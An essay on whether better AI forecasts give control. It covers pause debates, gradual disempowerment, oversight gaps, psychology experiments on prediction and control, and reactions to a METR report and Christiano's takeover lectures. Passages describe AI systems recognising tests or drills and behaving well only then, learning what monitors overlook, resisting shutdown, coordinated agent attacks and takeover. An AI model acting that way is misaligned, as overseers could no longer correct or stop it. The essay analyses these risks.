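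Earlier in 2026, the US government cited national security to block OpenAI and Anthropic from launching their newest models, then allowed the releases after receiving safety assurances. In June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Companies can still use a model for their own research before such a check, which is where the acceleration at Anthropic took place.

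The administration opposes a more formal system. Zvi reports in *AI #176 Part 2* that Sriram Krishnan, then leaving his post as a White House AI adviser, said Trump would never support a licensing agency and that holding back leading models for several weeks would probably harm American innovation. Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejected Amodei's September call to slow down, according to The Indian Express. Some of the people with the most power to slow the industry therefore don't think it should slow down. A better forecast might not change their minds, because they also disagree with supporters of a slowdown about how much harm a delay would do.

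Amodei wants a law that would let the government block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models, but he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes careful developers can make it safe. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and expects the work to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

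Hanson doubts that an international pause would remain limited. Regulators could keep it in force until their concerns were resolved, and he sees little sign that this will happen soon. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. Work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years at the central rate, $37,000 at the slowest and $37 at the fastest. Many more countries and companies could then afford AI of a given power, and regulators would have to watch all of them. He thinks this would in effect require a world government.

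The falling cost is a serious problem for a permanent ban on AI above a fixed level, but less of one for a delay of a year or two, when a few companies would still build the most capable models. Regulators could also track only the leading models and relax the rules for older ones. Hanson answers that a strict limit on the leaders would let a growing number of other developers catch up and come under the rules. That is true of a cap, but the leaders could still advance under a waiting period.

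A commenter on his post argues that delay would also help without a brilliant new theory, because haste makes companies careless with safety measures they already know. The commenter guesses that foolish mistakes cause nearly half the risk of an unregulated race. Nobody has measured that share, but failing to notice the classifier gap was a mistake of this sort, and so was OpenAI's managers missing the warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

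The record of 2026 supports the fourth premise only for delays of weeks. Companies accepted such delays even when the delays cost them money, and once or twice they acted before anything had gone wrong. No one has yet accepted a delay of a year or more, which Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

### A loss that nobody chooses

These measures all assume an identifiable danger and a moment to act on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how passive loss of control could happen without either. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and artists need an audience. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

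Ordinary decisions would be enough to cause a loss of control. A company replaces some staff with AI because its competitors have lower costs, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are quicker and often better. If organisations each year handed AI a fifth of the decisions that people still made, then after ten years people would make about 11% of the decisions they make today. Each step would be easy to forecast and might improve the service. The changes could also reinforce each other, since companies that need few workers might use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers.

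A gradual loss of control through delegation to AI would meet the first premise of the argument for control, because people could see it coming. The fourth premise would probably fail, because no benchmark score would cross a line on a particular day, and an organisation that refused to delegate would suffer the disadvantage alone while changing the outcome very little.

One objection is that people would keep their votes and property, and could use them to take decisions back. AI advisers might help them notice the problem and agree on what to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect these powers to weaken, because voters and owners would rely on AI for information and because a state that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less reason to listen to them. There is a partial parallel in some governments that live on oil revenue and are less answerable to their taxpayers. But Norway is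 rich in oil and democratic, so the outcome also depends on the institutions a country has beforehand.

The case for gradual disempowerment is still mostly theoretical, but it shows that people could have an accurate forecast for decades and still not change the outcome.

### Control without forecasts

Although forecasts don't guarantee control, a technology that surprises people can still be controlled. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but no move on the board could prevent them from switching it off. Banks can't predict which employee will commit fraud, so they require two people to approve large payments. Like a thermostat, these arrangements work by limiting the possible outcomes and correcting unwanted ones.

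Correcting problems as they appear works only if people notice a problem before it causes too much damage and can stop it and repair the harm. If AI agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions and a monitor catches 99% of them, about ten will get through. A bank could probably survive ten mistaken payments, but a laboratory might not survive ten releases of a dangerous virus. To prevent irreversible errors, people need to forecast at least which actions to forbid.

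Speed matters as much here as it did in Chicago. Suppose a harmful program doubles the number of computers it controls every hour. Defenders who respond after six hours face 64 times as many infected machines as at the start. After a day, they face nearly 17 million times as many, unless the program runs out of computers first. Defenders who react in the first hour might contain the program easily even if they hadn't predicted its growth, but those who respond later might fail even with a perfect forecast.

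Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap even if AI makes no more mistakes than people do. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in earlier years. If the company had the same number of reviewers with the same tools, each line would get an eighth as much attention. AI tools might make up for the lost attention, but someone would have to check those tools.

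The comparison with a thermostat is imperfect because an AI system, unlike the weather, might respond to the methods used to control it. It might recognise a test and behave well until the test is over, or learn which actions a monitor overlooks. People can control a system without being able to predict its next action, but they need to be able to predict that it will stop when they tell it to.

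## The feeling of losing control

When people say we are losing control of AI, they may be describing a real loss of options or only a feeling. The feeling can come from events that keep surprising them or that follow a forecast they dreaded. Psychologists have studied the separate effects of prediction and control since the 1960s, and their experiments help explain why an accurate forecast comforts some people and frightens others.

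### Shocks, warnings and off switches

In an experiment by the psychologist Jay Weiss, one rat could turn a wheel to switch off the shocks to its tail. A second rat received the same shocks but could do nothing about them, and a third received none. According to Myers, in *Health consequences of a loss of control*, the rat with the wheel was no more likely to develop ulcers than the rat that received no shocks, while the helpless rat was more likely to. The difference between the two shocked rats therefore came from control rather than the amount of pain.

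Other experiments from that period, by Weiss and by Martin Seligman, instead varied whether animals could predict the shocks. Animals that received a signal before each shock showed fewer signs of stress than animals that received the same shocks without one, although neither group could escape. One explanation is that the signal gives an animal time to brace itself. Another is that the animal can relax whenever there is no signal. Suppose a shock comes every ten minutes on average, always after a ten-second tone. An animal that has learned this needs to be afraid less than 2% of the time, whereas an animal that never hears a tone could be shocked at any moment.

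If the second explanation is right, a forecast calms people mainly when they can safely assume that no warning means no danger. AI forecasts rarely allow that assumption. Anthropic told investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards, so a month without a warning is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

Predictability and control affect people in similar ways. *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress on Eating* (Klein, Faraday and Quigley, 2004) summarises experiments that David Glass and Jerome Singer published in 1972. Unpredictable, uncontrollable noise disrupted people's work only briefly before they adapted. But after the noise stopped, they were more easily frustrated, gave up sooner and did worse on tasks. These aftereffects were smaller if the noise had been predictable or if people had believed they could control it.

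Believing that one has control can help even when the belief is false. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe a study in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Some had a dial and were told it would lower the carbon dioxide. The dial did nothing, but these patients had fewer panic symptoms and felt less anxious.

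These experiments used brief, unpleasant events in a laboratory, so they can't show how people respond to a danger that may take years to arrive. But they show that feeling in control, having control and being able to predict what will happen are three different things.

### How strong is the illusion of control?

The psychologist Ellen Langer argued in 1975 that people often believe they can influence outcomes that depend only on chance. In one experiment, office workers bought a lottery ticket for $1. Twenty-seven of them chose their ticket and 26 received one from the experimenter. When she offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others.

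In another of her experiments, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. She then offered to exchange everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their old ticket, compared with 32% of the others. If this was an illusion of control, it led people to turn down a better option.

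The evidence that choice causes an illusion of control has not held up well. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first seven, people who chose their own lottery numbers or colours did not feel more likely to win. For example, people who chose their numbers rated their chances of winning at 5.49 on average on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. *Click'n'Roll*, an experiment with real money at stake, also found no illusion of control in people's bets or beliefs.

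Langer's results have other possible explanations. Her tickets had pictures of football players on them, so people may have asked for more money because they had picked a favourite. They may also have expected to regret selling a ticket that went on to win.

Klusowski and colleagues also point out that some people already believe certain tickets are luckier. Suppose 30% of people think the middle of three tickets is lucky. If everyone can choose, all of those people will take it. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only a third of them, or 10% of all participants, will get it. So more people will be confident of winning when they choose their ticket, even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs.

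A related finding has replicated somewhat better. In 1975 Langer and Jane Roth reported that people who won often at the start of a game of chance thought they were better at predicting its outcomes. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one successful replication, with a smaller effect than expected, and one with mixed results.

Early success can make AI forecasters too confident about questions on which they have no record. This can happen even though forecasting AI isn't pure chance and some early successes, such as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, required skill.

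Clark and Wohl describe another way prediction can substitute for control. Gamblers who can't influence a game may take a losing streak as a sign that a win is due, which makes an unpredictable situation feel easier to master. People who follow every new AI benchmark may similarly feel less helpless because they know what is coming, although they are no more able to change it.

### Dread and the unknown

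Prediction and control also seem to matter separately when people judge technologies. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Two factors explained much of the pattern in the ratings. "Dread" covered risks that people feared on a gut level and that could kill many at once. "Unknown" covered risks that were new, delayed or poorly understood. In later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), lack of control was part of dread.

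In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants rated each item on nine scales, including how far a person could avoid harm through skill or care and how well science understood the risk. They found the same two factors, but dread had more influence on the ratings than in 1978 and was more closely tied to whether a risk was uncontrollable.

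Participants rated the risk of nuclear power at 64 and of motor vehicles at 50, on a scale where each person gave their least risky item a 10. Cars kill and injure far more people, but a driver has some control over the car.

AI was not on the list, though it would probably score high on both factors. Better forecasts could make it less unknown without making it less dreaded. The study doesn't prove this, because it compared the average ratings of different hazards and did not test what happens when people learn more about one of them.

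### Surprise and foreseen inevitability

People can feel they are losing control of AI when it advances faster than they expected or does something they had not imagined. They can also feel this when events match a forecast they feared and nobody seems able to change them. Accurate forecasts reduce surprise, but they can strengthen the sense of inevitability, because each correct prediction suggests that the next will also come true.

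A forecast gives the chance of an outcome, whereas control depends on how much people can change that chance. Two people might both think there is a 50% chance of an AI disaster if nobody acts, but one believes a pause would cut it to 10% and the other believes it would cut it only to 48%. The first would think people have a great deal of control, and the second would think they have almost none.

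A person can become more worried about a bad outcome and also come to think that people have more control over it. Suppose someone used to think the outcome had a 10% chance of happening and that action could reduce this to 8%. If they now think the chance is 50% and that action could reduce it to 10%, their forecast is much worse, but they have far more reason to act.

A belief that nothing can be done may become partly true if people act on it. Maier and Seligman's *Learned Helplessness* describes dogs that received electric shocks they could not escape. Later, in a different situation where they could have escaped, the dogs failed to learn how, because the first shocks had been uncontrollable and not merely painful.

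AI companies could reason their way into giving up, a result similar to that seen in laboratory dogs. Suppose a pause works only if five companies all join, and each company thinks every other has an independent 70% chance of joining. Each would then put the chance that all four others join at only 24%, and might decide that trying is pointless. If each thought every other had a 95% chance of joining, that figure would rise to 81%. The technology and laws could be the same in both cases, with only the companies' expectations of each other differing.

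### The reactions of November 2026

Both kinds of feeling appeared after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. He and his co-authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. His reaction seems to be mostly surprise, since the report moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

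Daniel Kokotajlo's case is more mixed. The speed-up surprised him, because in August he had given it a less than 4% chance. But it also made his earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, look more accurate. He wrote that an intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", and that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

Zvi says the finding did not surprise him, and he called the situation grim. His reaction is closest to a sense of having foreseen something inevitable, but he doesn't think the outcome is fixed. He writes that governments could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop. He considers it unlikely, though realistic, that humanity will lose the ability to change course in 2027. He also thinks some people had changed their views too little before the report and may now be overreacting to it.

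They meant different things by losing control. After Lifland's post, a commenter known as janus asked whether people had something concrete in mind, such as AI preventing humans from shutting it down. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, such as gradual disempowerment. Janus also asked, "what if we already lost control 3 months ago?" Zvi distinguishes a visible takeover by AI from a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer, in practice, change what happens. People could pass that point without noticing.

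### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano gave the fullest public argument for alarm that month, in three Hinton Lectures. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety at the US government's main AI agency, but was speaking only for himself. He said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk even within 6 to 12 months. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military.

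He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the actual chance is much lower, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also said that any number is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events to calculate it from.

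Christiano thinks the danger is terrible but that developers' choices can affect it. He wants them to slow down now, until they have the security and governance they would need to stop later. He isn't saying that disaster is inevitable, though his forecast may make a listener feel that it is.

He also said that recent events were roughly what one might expect shortly before something really bad. How much this should worry us depends on how likely the same events would be if no disaster were coming. Suppose the chance of seeing them is 80% before a disaster and 40% otherwise. Someone who started with a 10% chance of disaster should then raise it to about 18%. If the events were equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

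The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, would probably be more likely in a world where AI is heading for a takeover. But it could also happen in a world where companies learn from such failures and fix them. Nobody can measure how likely the attack would be in each world, which is another reason Christiano's estimate is hard to check.

### How much weight the alarm deserves

A Mother Jones article describes the people who fear an AI takeover as a small world, and calls the idea that AI could overthrow a government by May 2027 an outlier. Even within that group, the consensus is that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away. The article quotes a sceptic who said METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, one of the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. The day before the article came out, OpenAI had reported only a small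 increase in its own pace.

A worry can look better supported than it is when the people who share it are closely connected. Cotra and Christiano are married, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the project at Anthropic, one co-author of METR's report received and declined a job offer from the company. None of this shows that anyone was biased, and such ties could as easily make people too lenient towards a company as too alarmed.

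The larger problem is that people who read the same reports and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as reliable as that of 1.8 independent forecasters. The real correlation is unknown, but Lifland and his co-authors said METR's report was the biggest influence on their new forecasts. Their revisions and those of other readers are therefore largely interpretations of the same evidence. But people close to the companies may know things that outsiders don't, so it would be a mistake to ignore them just because they know each other.

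The alarm had not obviously spread to the general public before 2026. At the end of 2025, only 0.625% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, in the polling that Epoch AI used to score the AI Digest's forecasts. But this tells us little about concern over losing control, because someone who was very worried about AI and slightly more worried about prices would have named prices. The result also predates METR's report and the attack on Hugging Face.

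### False calm and false alarm

A smooth curve can make people calmer than they should be. The people in Glass and Singer's experiments adapted to the noise but did worse on tasks afterward, and a society might similarly get used to steady progress in AI. If an index rises by about 15 points every year, each new model looks like a familiar step up from the last. The curve does not show whether people can still correct the system, or whether they have had time to prepare for what it can now do.

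A threshold in a company's safety policy could be like the panic patients' dial. It may reassure people because it looks like something they can use to stop dangerous development, but it gives real control only if crossing it leads someone to act and the action makes a difference.

People can also be alarmed without good reason. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue that risks experts consider minor often cause strong public concern because psychological, social and cultural processes can amplify people's response to a hazard. An attack by hundreds of cooperating AI agents is vivid, so people will remember it better than millions of tasks on which agents did what their users wanted.

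Incidents may also increase just because people use AI more. If one task in a million goes badly wrong, agents that do ten million tasks a day will cause about ten incidents a day. If use grows fivefold, they will cause about 50, even though they behave no worse. More people would be harmed, so some extra concern would be justified, but the increase would not show that AI had become harder to control.

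An incident that does little damage but reveals a mistaken assumption can also justify more alarm than a more damaging one whose causes everyone already understood. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, but OpenAI learned from it that its agents could cooperate in ways it had not expected.

### What a real loss of options would look like

If people are really losing control of AI, some of the things they can do now will stop working or become too expensive. Several of these changes are measurable:

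- **Stopping a system.** OpenAI was able to pause training several times in 2026. Companies could record how long each halt takes and whether any agents keep running. Longer delays or failed halts would be direct evidence of a loss of control.
- **Doing without AI.** OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. If the answer rose to 80%, they would in effect be saying that two people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, and switching the agents off would be much harder to accept.
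- **Taking back decisions.** A hospital or ministry could work without AI for a day, as some organisations already practise working without their computers. If staff did worse each year, they would be losing the ability to take the work back.
- **Buying time.** Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks. If competition became so intense that no company could afford even a week, the companies would have lost an option, whatever their models could do.

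These measures have weaknesses. A halt may go more smoothly in a planned drill than in an emergency, and an AI system that recognises drills might cooperate only during them. People may also depend on a technology they still control, as most cities depend on electricity.

We can check whether the feeling of losing control reflects a real loss of options. If it does, it should ease when people gain new ways to slow AI down, even if their forecasts of its capabilities stay the same. It should also grow when people lose such options without any model getting better, as when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Forecasters could make this easier to test by publishing both the chance of disaster if nobody acts and the chance if people take the best action still available. If only the first number rises, forecasters are more worried about AI but don't believe people have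 lost control of it. If the gap narrows because the second number has risen, they believe people are running out of ways to change the outcome.
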